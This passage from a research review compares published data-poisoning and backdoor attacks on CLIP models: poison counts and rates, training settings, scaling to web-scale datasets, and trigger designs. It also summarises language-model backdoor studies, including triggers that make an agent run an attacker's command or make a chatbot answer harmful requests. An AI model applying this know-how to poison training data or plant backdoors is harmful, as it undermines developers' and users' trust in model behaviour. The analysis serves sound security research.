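Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained three models on CC3M that differed only in the number of poisoned pairs. The attack success rate was 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1% with 300, and 99.94% with 1,500. They trained each model for 64 epochs in batches of 128 pairs. The target label was always "banana", and the poison captions followed the wording of the zero-shot test, as in "a photo of a banana".

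The table lists these results alongside others for targeted poisoning and for backdoors with a plain patch. All come from models trained from scratch without a defence.

| Source | Year | Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Models | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 2021 | Targeted | 3 million (CC3M) | 3 | 0.0001% | 32 | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 2021 | Targeted | 15 million (YFCC) | 15 | 0.0001% | 32 | 20% |
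| Yang and colleagues, RoCLIP | 2023 | Targeted | 1 million (from CC3M) | 50 for each of 16 images | 0.005% for each image | 1 | 93.75% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2025 | Targeted | 2.3 million (from CC3M) | about 230 | 0.01% | 1 | 100% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 2021 | Backdoor | 3 million (CC3M) | 300 | 0.01% | 32 | about 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Backdoor | 3 million (CC3M) | 75 | 0.0025% | 1 | 95.26% |
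| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Backdoor | 3 million (CC3M) | 300 | 0.01% | 1 | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Backdoor | 3 million (CC3M) | 1,500 | 0.05% | 1 | 99.94% |
| Yang and colleagues, RoCLIP | 2023 | Backdoor | 1 million (from CC3M) | 150 | 0.015% | 1 | 78% |
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 2024 | Backdoor | 3 million (CC3M) | about 1,500 | 0.05% | 1 | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2025 | Backdoor | 2.3 million (from CC3M) | about 230 | 0.01% | 1 | 100% |

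When Bansal and colleagues used 20 times as many poisoned pairs, the ASR rose by less than five percentage points. They didn't test fewer than 75 pairs, so their results don't show where the attack starts to fail under their settings.

The targeted results are harder to compare than they look. The RoCLIP experiment paired each of 16 chosen images with 50 captions, so the 800 poisoned pairs made up 0.08% of the dataset. The relevant rate for each image is 0.005%, which is still 50 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis got a 40% ASR. The 100% ASR from Huang and colleagues appears to describe one image in one model, since they chose a single image at random and every targeted ASR they list is either 0% or 100%.

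Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 93.25% for a patch on 1 million pairs, but it is unclear how many pairs they poisoned. They first give a rate of 0.05% for all datasets (500 pairs here), then 0.5% for this dataset (5,000 pairs). Two of their other figures for undefended CLIP on this dataset, 71.0% and 99.3%, match those in the SafeCLIP paper for the same attacks. Some of these baselines may therefore come from that paper, where the poisoning rate for those two attacks was 0.15%.

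### What could explain the gap

Huang and colleagues deliberately followed most of the 2021 set-up, so their experiment is the most useful for ruling out explanations for the disagreement. The next table compares the three groups that tested a patch at a 0.01% poisoning rate on CC3M. The number of exposures is how many times training used a poisoned pair (the poison count multiplied by the number of epochs).

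| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at 0.01% | about 50% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Training pairs | 3 million | 3 million | 2.3 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 | 30 |
| Weight updates | 88,000 | 1,500,000 | 67,000 |
| Exposures at 0.01% | 9,000 | 19,200 | 6,900 |
| Optimiser | Momentum SGD | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
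| Target label | Random ImageNet class | "banana" | "banana" |
| Poison captions | Copied from the dataset | Worded like the test | Worded like the test |

Chance may contribute to the disagreement, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A backdoor that worked in only half of all training runs could still score 100% in a single run. However, Bansal and colleagues' runs with 75 and 300 pairs and Huang and colleagues' run all scored above 95%, which would happen only one time in eight with such a backdoor. Huang and colleagues also got 100% and 96.9% at the same rate on two other datasets, which lowers the probability to one in 32.

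More training might help a model learn the trigger. Yang and colleagues stopped their RoCLIP experiments at 24 epochs partly because they thought longer training made poisoning easier. Yet Bansal and colleagues' model with 75 poisoned pairs reached 95% attack success after 4,800 exposures to poisoned pairs, while the 2021 models reached about 50% after 9,000.

Batch size changes how much each exposure to a poisoned pair counts. The loss is an average over the batch, so one poisoned pair contributes about 1/128 of it in a batch of 128 and 1/1,024 in a batch of 1,024. Adding up these shares over the whole of training gives a rough measure of the poison's influence. The sum is 37.5 for Bansal and colleagues' 75 pairs (4,800 exposures/128) and 8.8 for the 300 pairs in the 2021 experiment (9,000 exposures/1,024). By this measure, the 75 pairs had about four times the influence of the 300, which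 could account for some of the difference between the two experiments.

It can't explain why Huang and colleagues got twice the ASR of Carlini and Terzis with the same batch size and number of epochs, fewer model updates, and poison with a lower total influence (6.7). At least one other factor must matter.

Some evidence also suggests that CLIP learns poisoned pairs early, so a few dozen extra epochs may add little. In the SafeCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues found that after one epoch at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, poisoned pairs no longer stood out from clean pairs in image-caption similarity. The caption-based poisoning attack in *ToxicTextCLIP* reached an ASR of 50% by the second epoch on CC3M. However, the first result measures similarity rather than ASR, and the second is for a different kind of attack. Nobody has published the ASR of a plain patch after each epoch under the 2021 settings.

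An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. Momentum SGD moves each weight in proportion to a running average of its recent slopes. AdamW also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its slopes usually are, so a weight whose slope is usually near zero can still move a long way when a larger slope occurs. A model trained with AdamW may therefore more readily learn a trigger that appears in only one pair out of 10,000. Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times that of the 2021 experiments.

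This is conjecture, since none of these groups trained models on the same poisoned dataset with both optimisers. It is also unclear which optimiser was used for the 2021 models. Carlini and Terzis name momentum SGD, but they also write that they followed all of CLIP's hyperparameters, and OpenAI trained CLIP with a form of Adam.

The choice of target label may partly explain why the papers disagree. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" because it is an ImageNet class and appears often in CC3M. A class drawn at random could be much harder to target, such as the tench, a freshwater fish that web captions probably mention far less often than bananas. An attacker who copies captions from the dataset would have few tench captions to choose from, and the text encoder would have learned little about the word's meaning. If the 2021 attack worked well for common words and badly for rare ones, its average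 over random classes could be 50% even though "banana" alone would have scored much higher. Comparing ten common classes with ten rare ones would test this, but none of these papers does so.

When the poison captions match the test prompts, training pulls triggered images directly towards the sentences that the zero-shot classifier will use. Captions copied from the dataset mention the target in many contexts, so their pull is less direct. Repeated wording may also be easier to learn. Bansal and colleagues found that image-caption similarity rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean pairs during training, whereas Yang and colleagues based RoCLIP on the observation that it rises more slowly for poisoned pairs early in training. Different captions could be one reason, but the two groups also used different attacks and batch sizes.

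Two results suggest that wording is not the whole explanation. In the SafeCLIP experiments, the captions came from the dataset and the target was a random class, as in 2021, and the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time, though only one class was tested, at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. Bansal and colleagues trained a linear probe on the image encoder of their model poisoned with 1,500 pairs, and the backdoor fooled the probe 89.81% of the time. The probe uses no text, so a match between the poison captions and the test prompts can't produce that result by itself.

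Carlini and Terzis did isolate the effect of **the patch's position**, using eight models for each setting and the z-score as their measure. With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch that always sat in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while one placed at random gave almost zero. Above 300 pairs, random placement worked better. The result at 75 pairs widens the disagreement with Bansal and colleagues, who placed their patch at random and still got 95% from the same number of pairs.

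Their near-zero z-score means that the 2021 models had hardly learned to respond to the trigger. A poor match between the poison captions and the test prompts would put the cluster of triggered images in the wrong place but would not remove it, so some difference in training or in the trigger itself is probably involved. Bansal and colleagues filled their patch with random noise instead of a checkerboard, which may also have made it easier to find.

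Many training programs use data augmentation, randomly altering each image every time they use it, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. In the RoCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues measured the effect on 100,000 pairs, of which 90 carried a backdoor and 15 a targeted attack. They cropped, flipped, recoloured and blurred the images, and replaced words in the captions with synonyms, swapped words or deleted them. The backdoor's ASR fell from 42.3% to 0.33%, and the targeted attack's fell from 75% to 12.5%. This is the largest effect any of these groups has isolated, but it comes from comparing just one model trained with augmentation and one trained without it.

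How training uses the altered images seems to matter. Bansal and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP loss on the original pairs and added a second loss that compared each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the patch still succeeded 90.72% of the time. Augmentation probably doesn't explain the difference between the 2021 and 2025 results, since both groups worked from the OpenCLIP code and Huang and colleagues kept its default augmentation. A lack of augmentation could help explain the high scores of Bansal and colleagues, who don't describe any in their ordinary pretraining.

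Many of CC3M's web addresses have stopped working, and Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of its image-caption pairs. Some of the images they found were just notices that the original was no longer available, still paired with the original caption. They expected these losses to lower clean accuracy but not the attack success rate. That is plausible because they kept the poison rate at 0.01%, and so used fewer poisoned pairs than Carlini and Terzis did, but they had no complete copy of the dataset for comparison.

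The experiments have isolated the effects of the poison count, the position of the patch and data augmentation. The effects of the target label, the caption wording, the optimiser, the batch size and the missing pairs are still conjecture. Most plausibly, the label and captions explain much of the gap at 300 pairs, and the training settings also matter, especially at 75. Testing two options each for the label, the captions and the optimiser would require eight combinations. Training eight models for each combination, at 100 GPU-hours per model, would take 6,400 GPU-hours, less than the backdoor runs of 2021 took.

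In the meantime, the higher figures are the safer guide for assessing the threat, because an attacker can write captions that resemble the test prompts and can often pick a common word as the target. The 50% figure applies to an attacker who does neither.

### How researchers choose a poison rate

Many published poisoning rates don't come from a systematic comparison. A researcher testing a defence needs an attack that works, and may raise the rate until it does. Huang and colleagues report that they took the 0.01% rate for the patch on a ResNet-50 from Carlini and Terzis, and for other triggers searched a coarse grid for the lowest rate that guaranteed a high ASR.

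Reporting the first poisoning rate at which an attack succeeds can make that rate look more dependable than it is. Suppose an attack either works fully or fails, and works in 50% of runs at a rate of 0.01%, 80% at 0.03% and all runs at 0.1%. Many teams each train one model at the lowest rate, move to the next rate if the attack fails, and report the first success. Half of them will report 0.01%, 40% will report 0.03%, and 10% will report 0.1%. Every team will report an attack success rate close to 100%, including those at 0.01%, where the average across all runs is 50%.

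A coarse grid can also push the reported rate too high. If researchers test only 0.01% and 0.1%, a trigger that needs 0.02% will be reported as needing 0.1%. A list of such rates is therefore weak evidence of how the ASR rises with the poison count. To measure this, researchers have to vary only the poison count and report the failures too, as Carlini and Terzis did with their z-scores.

A poisoning rate that works for one set-up may not work for another. Huang and colleagues used 0.1% for most of their other triggers and got ASRs between 67% and 98% with a ResNet-50. At the same rates, the ASRs were between 12% and 96% with a vision transformer (an image encoder that processes a picture as a sequence of small squares). They used 0.1% for the plain patch on the transformer, ten times the rate for the ResNet-50, and don't report a result for the transformer at 0.01%.

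In the SafeCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.15% of pairs for triggers other than the patch, saying that at lower rates these triggers "cannot poison CLIP successfully". Bansal and colleagues had already reached more than 99% attack success with two of the same triggers at 0.05%. The minimum rate that Yang and colleagues found was specific to their training settings, captions and targets.

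Some papers reuse other rates from earlier work out of habit. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, poisons 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%) with the target "banana", as Bansal and colleagues did when they poisoned OpenAI's finished model. That rate applies to ten epochs of fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.000001, so it isn't comparable to poisoning 0.01% of the data for a model trained from scratch, and nobody has presented it as the lowest rate that works.

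Summaries of the 2021 backdoor result also leave out its success rate, which was about 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The 2021 paper's own abstract gives the poisoning rate without it. Huang and colleagues write that an attacker can achieve an "almost perfect" ASR at this poisoning rate, which is true of their own model. They also write that they reproduced the 2021 results except for clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write that 0.01% can "reliably induce targeted misclassification".

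### The comparison with supervised learning

Carlini and Terzis compared their poisoning rates with the roughly 1% that earlier attacks on supervised classifiers had needed. On that basis, a backdoor in CLIP needs a rate 100 times lower, and a targeted attack needs one 10,000 times lower. Huang and colleagues cite a range of 1% to 10% for supervised learning. Papers on CLIP often repeat the comparison, but the attacks being compared differ in more than the type of model.

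The 1% figure is for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker is not allowed to attach false labels. The attacks on CLIP at 0.01% and 0.0001% attach false captions, which is much easier. In clean-label attacks on CLIP, Bansal and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the data and got an ASR of 83.58%, and Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.07% and got 95.0%. These poisoning rates are 14 to 20 times lower than 1%, whereas 0.01% is 100 times lower.

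The mismatch is even greater for targeted poisoning. Someone who could add several copies of a dog photograph to a supervised dataset, each labelled "banana", would also expect the model to memorise it, since a false label controls such a model more directly than a false caption controls CLIP. Attackers on supervised datasets face stricter limits mainly because people check the labels. CLIP can therefore be poisoned at such low rates in good part because nobody reads the captions, and the contrastive loss may matter less.

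Percentages are also misleading when datasets differ in size. CIFAR-10, a common dataset in supervised experiments, has 50,000 training images, so 1% of it is 500 images. In CC3M, 0.01% is 300 pairs. The rates differ by a factor of 100, but the counts differ by less than a factor of two. Bansal and colleagues' 75 pairs are still well below 500, so CLIP may be easier to poison than a supervised classifier, but none of these groups tested this by training a supervised classifier on the same poisoned images.

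## Does a larger training set weaken the attack?

In a 2021 experiment, adding clean data to increase the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs had almost no effect on a backdoor planted with 300 poisoned pairs, but it weakened one planted with 75. Among the CLIP experiments described here that poisoned the data from the start of training, the largest used 15 million pairs, so any figure for 400 million or several billion pairs is an extrapolation. That extrapolation depends on whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data determines the attack's success.

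### Fixed count and fixed rate

Researchers can enlarge a poisoned training set in two ways. In a fixed-count experiment, they add only clean pairs, so the poison rate falls. In a fixed-rate experiment, they also add enough poisoned pairs to keep the rate constant, so the poison count rises. The table shows how much the two designs differ if both start with 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million.

| Training pairs | Poison rate with 300 poisoned pairs | Poisoned pairs at a rate of 0.01% |
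|---|---|---|
| 3 million (CC3M) | 0.01% | 300 |
| 15 million (YFCC subset) | 0.002% | 1,500 |
| 400 million (OpenAI's CLIP data) | 0.000075% | 40,000 |
| 5.85 billion (LAION-5B) | 0.000005% | 585,000 |

A fixed number of poisoned images represents an attacker who controls a few hundred images however many the developer collects, while a fixed rate assumes that the attacker's holdings grow in proportion to the dataset. In its account of a language-model study discussed below, Anthropic calls the fixed-rate assumption unrealistic because, for large models, it implies amounts of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

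One simple way to describe the possibilities is to suppose that the number of poisoned pairs needed for a given success rate grows as a power of the dataset size:

$$
n(N) = n_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\alpha}
$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of poisoned pairs needed in a dataset of $N_0$ pairs, and $n(N)$ is the number needed in a dataset of $N$ pairs. If $\alpha = 0$, only the count of poisoned pairs matters, so adding clean data does not dilute the poison, while if $\alpha = 1$, only the poisoning rate matters. As the dataset grows, success should fall in a fixed-count experiment whenever $\alpha$ is above 0, and rise in a fixed-rate experiment whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. But an attack that already succeeds nearly every time will show little change in either experiment, and many published results come from such attacks.

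### Adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned pairs

Carlini and Terzis could not train on larger datasets, so they used subsets of CC3M as small as 50,000 pairs. They again measured the backdoor with the z-score. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed almost constant as the training set grew and the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed steady up to a million pairs, then dropped at two and three million. That drop was the only statistically significant change in the experiment.

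Training used the 300 poisoned pairs 9,000 times in total at every dataset size, so only the amount of clean training between them changed. With 50,000 pairs, training took about 1,500 weight updates, and an average batch of 1,024 contained six poisoned pairs. With 3 million pairs, it took 88,000 updates, and only about one batch in ten contained any poisoned pairs. The model still kept the association despite the additional clean batches. A plausible explanation is that ordinary photographs almost never contain the checkerboard patch, so training on them does little to change what the model has learned about it.

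Carlini and Terzis suggest that once the model has seen the poison often enough, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. They conclude that a larger dataset does not prevent the attack from succeeding.

The same results also fit the opposite view, that only the rate matters. The 75 pairs still worked among 1 million, a rate of 0.0075%, but had weakened among 2 million, a rate of 0.00375%. If every backdoor in this set-up starts to fail somewhere between those two rates, 300 pairs would start to fail in a dataset of between 4 and 8 million, and the experiment stopped at 3 million. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they would start to fail at between 16 and 32 million. The results for 75 pairs are hard to reconcile with $\alpha = 0$, but the results for 300 pairs don't distinguish between the other values.

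The ASR can also change while the z-score stays steady, because the z-score doesn't measure how close the triggered images are to the captions of the target class. A model trained on only 50,000 pairs has had little data from which to learn what those captions mean.

Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured the ASR directly. They trained three CLIP models, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs carrying a patch:

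| Training pairs | Poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% |
| 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% |
| 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% |

The lowest score is in the middle, so there is no sign of dilution. But 1,500 pairs were far more than this attack needed, since 75 had been enough for an ASR of 95% at 3 million. Even if only the poisoning rate mattered, the dataset would have to reach 60 million before 1,500 pairs were as diluted as those 75. The experiment therefore could not have detected dilution at 3 million, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

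A better test would use a poison count close to the point of failure and a wider range of sizes. For example, researchers could put 300 poisoned pairs into CC12M under the 2021 settings. If only the rate mattered, the backdoor should already be failing at 12 million pairs, but if $\alpha = 0.5$, it should still work. Huang and colleagues needed about 400 GPU-hours to train each model on CC12M, so eight models would take about 3,200.

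### Adding poison in proportion to the data

In the targeted attacks of 2021, three poisoned pairs in CC3M succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 pairs in the YFCC subset, the same share of the data, succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. But in this small comparison, 15 pairs worked less often than three, which would not be expected if only the count mattered.

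Chance could explain the lower figure on YFCC. With 32 models, 20% is about six successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 36%. For CC3M, the interval runs from 24% to 59%. The true rates might be equal, as $\alpha = 1$ predicts.

YFCC could also be harder to poison for reasons unrelated to size, such as the style of its Flickr captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) offers a partial check because it used a million pairs from each dataset. It attacked 24 chosen images with 35 poisoned captions each. An existing method of choosing the captions succeeded for 15 images on CC3M and 16 on YFCC, while the paper's own method succeeded for 23 and 22. The two datasets were therefore about equally easy to poison in this way when they were the same size. This makes dilution a more likely reason for the 2021 result, although 35 captions per image is many more than three or 15. The content of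 the dataset did matter for backdoors with a trigger in the text, as *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that YFCC needed more poisoned pairs than CC3M for a similar effect.

*ToxicTextCLIP* also varied the dataset size at a fixed poison rate, so larger datasets contained more poisoned pairs. On both datasets, attack success rose quickly as the number of poisoned pairs grew, then levelled off. The paper presents this as evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the training data. If only the rate mattered, success should have been the same at every dataset size.

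But training on a smaller dataset for the same number of epochs also means fewer weight updates. With the paper's usual ten epochs and batches of 512, a model trained on 100,000 pairs would get about 2,000 updates, compared with 19,500 for one trained on a million. The first model might learn the poison less well only because it has learned less overall. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hold both the poisoning rate and the number of updates constant.

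Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same poison rates on three datasets, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder each time. The datasets were CC12M, RedCaps (about 12 million images and captions from Reddit), and 2.3 million pairs from CC3M.

| Attack | Poison rate | ASR on CC3M | ASR on CC12M | ASR on RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| Patch, captions left true | 0.07% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
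| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 92.3% | 35.8% |
| Blended picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 61.7% | 97.9% |
| One chosen image | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

If Huang and colleagues had all of CC12M, their CC12M models were trained on about five times as many different poisoned pairs as their CC3M models. Three of the seven attacks did 8 to 21 percentage points better on CC12M, and two did slightly worse. The plain patch and the attack on one image were already at 100% on CC3M, so they could not improve.

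These results give at most mild support for a benefit from the higher count, because differences in the content of the datasets, or between training runs, are clearly large enough to hide or imitate an effect of size. RedCaps is about as large as CC12M and had the same poison rates, yet warping scored 56 points lower on it and the periodic pattern 36 points higher. Each figure comes from one model. Clean accuracy on CC12M also varied, from 27.1% for the model with the patch to 20.5% for the one with the photo filter, so the filter's score of 99.3% comes from a noticeably worse classifier.

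### Larger models

Developers usually train larger models when they have more data, and larger models seem easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis tested the effect of model size by shrinking their standard model, which had 29 million parameters. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it in every run.

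The range ends at about the size of a ResNet-50, one of the smallest image encoders that OpenAI tried for CLIP. The result therefore shows that a very small model can fail to learn a backdoor, but not whether a model ten times larger than a ResNet-50 would need less poison. Architecture can also matter more than size. The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues tested has more than twice as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but it had a lower ASR in six of the eight backdoor settings where both encoders had the same poison rate.

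In a recent language-model experiment, model size strongly affected the attack's success. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and poisoned 0.1% of it. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. In the most successful version, the ASR was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion.

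These percentages are not comparable with CLIP's. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. An agent that produces it in 8% of single attempts could reach 93% on this measure, since $1 - 0.92^{32} = 0.93$. The experiment also tested whether the backdoor survived the later rounds of clean training, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through those rounds. CLIP models are often used without this later training. The result makes it more plausible that a bigger CLIP model would need less poison, but it gives no estimate of how much less.

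### Evidence from language models

The largest fixed-count experiments are also on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text, following a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

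The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, when each was trained on the usual amount of text for its size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. In these experiments, the number of documents needed stayed between 100 and 250 while the training data grew more than twentyfold.

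That looks like $\alpha = 0$, but the models grew along with the data. If larger models learn from fewer examples, as the work of Hu and colleagues suggests, the growth in model size could cancel out the dilution. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text and found little difference, but at each model size, this test covers only a fourfold range of data.

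Their fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dataset sizes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

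This is good evidence that a neural network can learn a rare trigger from a nearly constant number of examples. CLIP's clean data rarely contains the trigger either, so the same reasoning could apply. But differences between the two cases could change the answer.

The threshold of 250 documents for language models can't be used to estimate how many images an attacker would need to poison CLIP. A language model learns the attacker's output directly from the poisoned text, whereas an attacker controls CLIP's answers only indirectly. CLIP also compares each poisoned image with every caption in its batch, so a larger batch adds competing captions. And language models usually train on each document about once, but the CLIP models of 2021 trained on each poisoned pair 30 times.

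### The poisoned model with 400 million pairs behind it

Bansal and colleagues reached a 94.6% attack success rate on OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Because they added the poison only after OpenAI had finished training the model, the result doesn't show that 1,500 poisoned pairs are enough among the 400 million used in the original training. The poisoning rate in fine-tuning was 0.3%, 30 times that of the best-known CLIP backdoor.

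The model never trained on a dataset with a poisoning rate of 0.0004%, which is 1,500 poisoned pairs divided by 400 million. It went through the fine-tuning data five times, so it trained on poisoned pairs 7,500 times, all at the very end of training. If an attacker had planted the same pairs on the web before OpenAI collected its data, they would have been scattered among 400 million others.

The experiment does show that long clean training did not protect the model from later poison. Souly and colleagues found the same in Pythia, a language model whose developers published copies saved at different stages of training. The researchers gave the same small number of fully poisoned batches to copies that had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of text. All three had learned the backdoor after about four batches.

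Clean data that comes after the poison can weaken the attack. In one of their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning, and the ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 further clean examples. Further clean training also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, though much more slowly. In a full CLIP training run, clean pairs come before, between and after the poisoned ones, and the poisoned pairs recur in every epoch. Fine-tuning a trained model on poisoned data tests only the effect of the clean pairs that come before the poison.

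### Estimates for web-scale data

If 300 of the 400 million pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP had been poisoned, the model would have been exposed to poisoned pairs 9,600 times over its 32 epochs, slightly more often than the 2021 models were. The backdoor should then have a similar chance of working, if success depends on the number of exposures.

But OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs instead of 1,024. Only about one batch in 41 would contain a poisoned pair, and that pair would contribute 1/32,768 of the batch's loss. Over all of training, these shares add up to 0.29, compared with 8.8 in 2021. If success depends on the poison's share of the weight updates, the attack would be about 30 times weaker.

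Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it needs a certain number of updates that include poison. If so, scattering a few hundred poisoned pairs thinly through a huge dataset should help the attack, because almost every exposure falls in a separate update. But they saw the effect only when poison made up a large part of the batch, and they did not test contrastive training.

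The formula with $\alpha$ shows how much depends on this. Starting from 300 pairs in 3 million, an attacker with 400 million pairs to contend with would need:

- 300 pairs if only the count matters ($\alpha = 0$)
- about 3,500 if $\alpha = 0.5$
- 40,000 if only the rate matters ($\alpha = 1$).

For LAION-5B, the corresponding numbers are 300, about 13,000 and 585,000. These estimates assume the same success rate as the original experiment, which was about 50% under the 2021 settings and 98% under those of Bansal and colleagues. They also leave out any advantage the attacker gets from a larger model.

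A single value of $\alpha$ may not hold over such a range. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied a related problem in language models: how much poison harms a model's performance on ordinary text. In their experiments, the relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power of the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

$$
\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
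$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. In a smooth mathematical model, $a$ would normally be 2, because a little poison shifts the best parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of that shift. To explain the other exponents, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and training caps their influence. A higher cap keeps more of that information but also gives the poison more influence.

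In this result, the harm scales with the poison rate raised to an exponent, which depends on how much data there is for each dimension of the problem. The exponent also depends on $q$, which describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, with a higher $q$ meaning fewer of them. If the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$. If each dimension gets a very large number of examples, it is $2 - 2/q$. For $q = 3$, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would then reduce the harm by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second.

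Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, so neither exponent can replace $\alpha$ in the estimates above. But in their theory, the scaling law changes with the balance between data and model size, and the same could be true of CLIP. If so, even a precise value of $\alpha$ from datasets of 3 to 15 million pairs might not hold at 400 million, unless researchers also scaled the model, batch size and length of training as developers do.

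## How does the design of an image trigger change the result?

A trigger's attack success rate (ASR) depends on the image encoder, the dataset and the training as well as on the trigger itself. In 2025 tests, a trigger that slightly warps the image worked on 83.8% of test images with one encoder and 12.2% with another, at the same poison rate. In 2023, a different group got 99% with the same kind of trigger at half that poison rate. Most published comparisons use only one trained model per trigger.

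### The standard triggers

Most of the triggers in CLIP experiments come from earlier work on supervised image classifiers.

| Trigger | Change to the picture | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | A small square, such as a checkerboard, covers part of the picture | Whether the model learns a backdoor at all |
| Blended | A second picture, or random noise, shows faintly through the whole image | Whether a faint, spread-out pattern is enough |
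| SIG | A regular signal, such as faint stripes, runs across the image | Whether a simple repeating pattern is enough |
| WaNet | Small local shifts bend the image | Whether a backdoor needs an added pattern |
| Nashville | A photo filter changes the colours | Whether an ordinary-looking edit can be a trigger |
| SSBA | A faint pattern that differs from picture to picture | Whether the pattern has to stay the same |
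| Clean-label patch | A patch, but only on pictures whose captions already name the target | Whether the attack works when every caption is true |

The patch, the blend and the stripes fit the masking formula given earlier, with one fixed pattern for all pictures. Bansal and colleagues set the blend's mask to 0.2 at every pixel, so the new image is $0.8x + 0.2n$, where $n$ is random noise. A pixel with brightness 0.5 becomes 0.58 where the noise is 0.9. For the warp and the filter, the change to each pixel depends on the picture, so no fixed pattern appears in every poisoned image, and the model has to recognise a kind of distortion.

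Bansal and colleagues call the blend and the warp invisible. That seems too strong for the blend, which can change a pixel by up to a fifth of the full brightness range. On a plain mid-grey picture, the blend's average squared change is about 0.0033, compared with 0.0013 for a black-and-white patch covering 0.5% of the area. The blend alters the picture more, though it may be harder to notice because it is spread out. ASR doesn't measure visibility, so assessing it requires a test with human viewers.

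The clean-label patch addresses a different weakness, the visible mismatch between a poisoned image and its caption. A street scene captioned "a photo of a banana" is plainly mismatched, but a patched picture of bananas with a true caption looks much less suspicious. The attack is less effective with true captions, though. With 1,500 poisoned pairs each, Bansal and colleagues got an ASR of 83.58% with true captions and 99.94% with false ones. A likely reason is that the model can already match a true caption to the bananas, so it relies less on the patch.

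Clean-label attacks can also run short of suitable pictures. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on triggers designed for CLIP, used 1,900 image-caption pairs of bananas from CC3M to design its trigger. If CC3M has few other banana pairs, poisoning 1,500 would alter nearly four-fifths of them, although that is only 0.05% of the dataset. This would limit an attacker who alters existing pages, but not one who publishes new pictures of bananas with true captions.

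### Patch size and position

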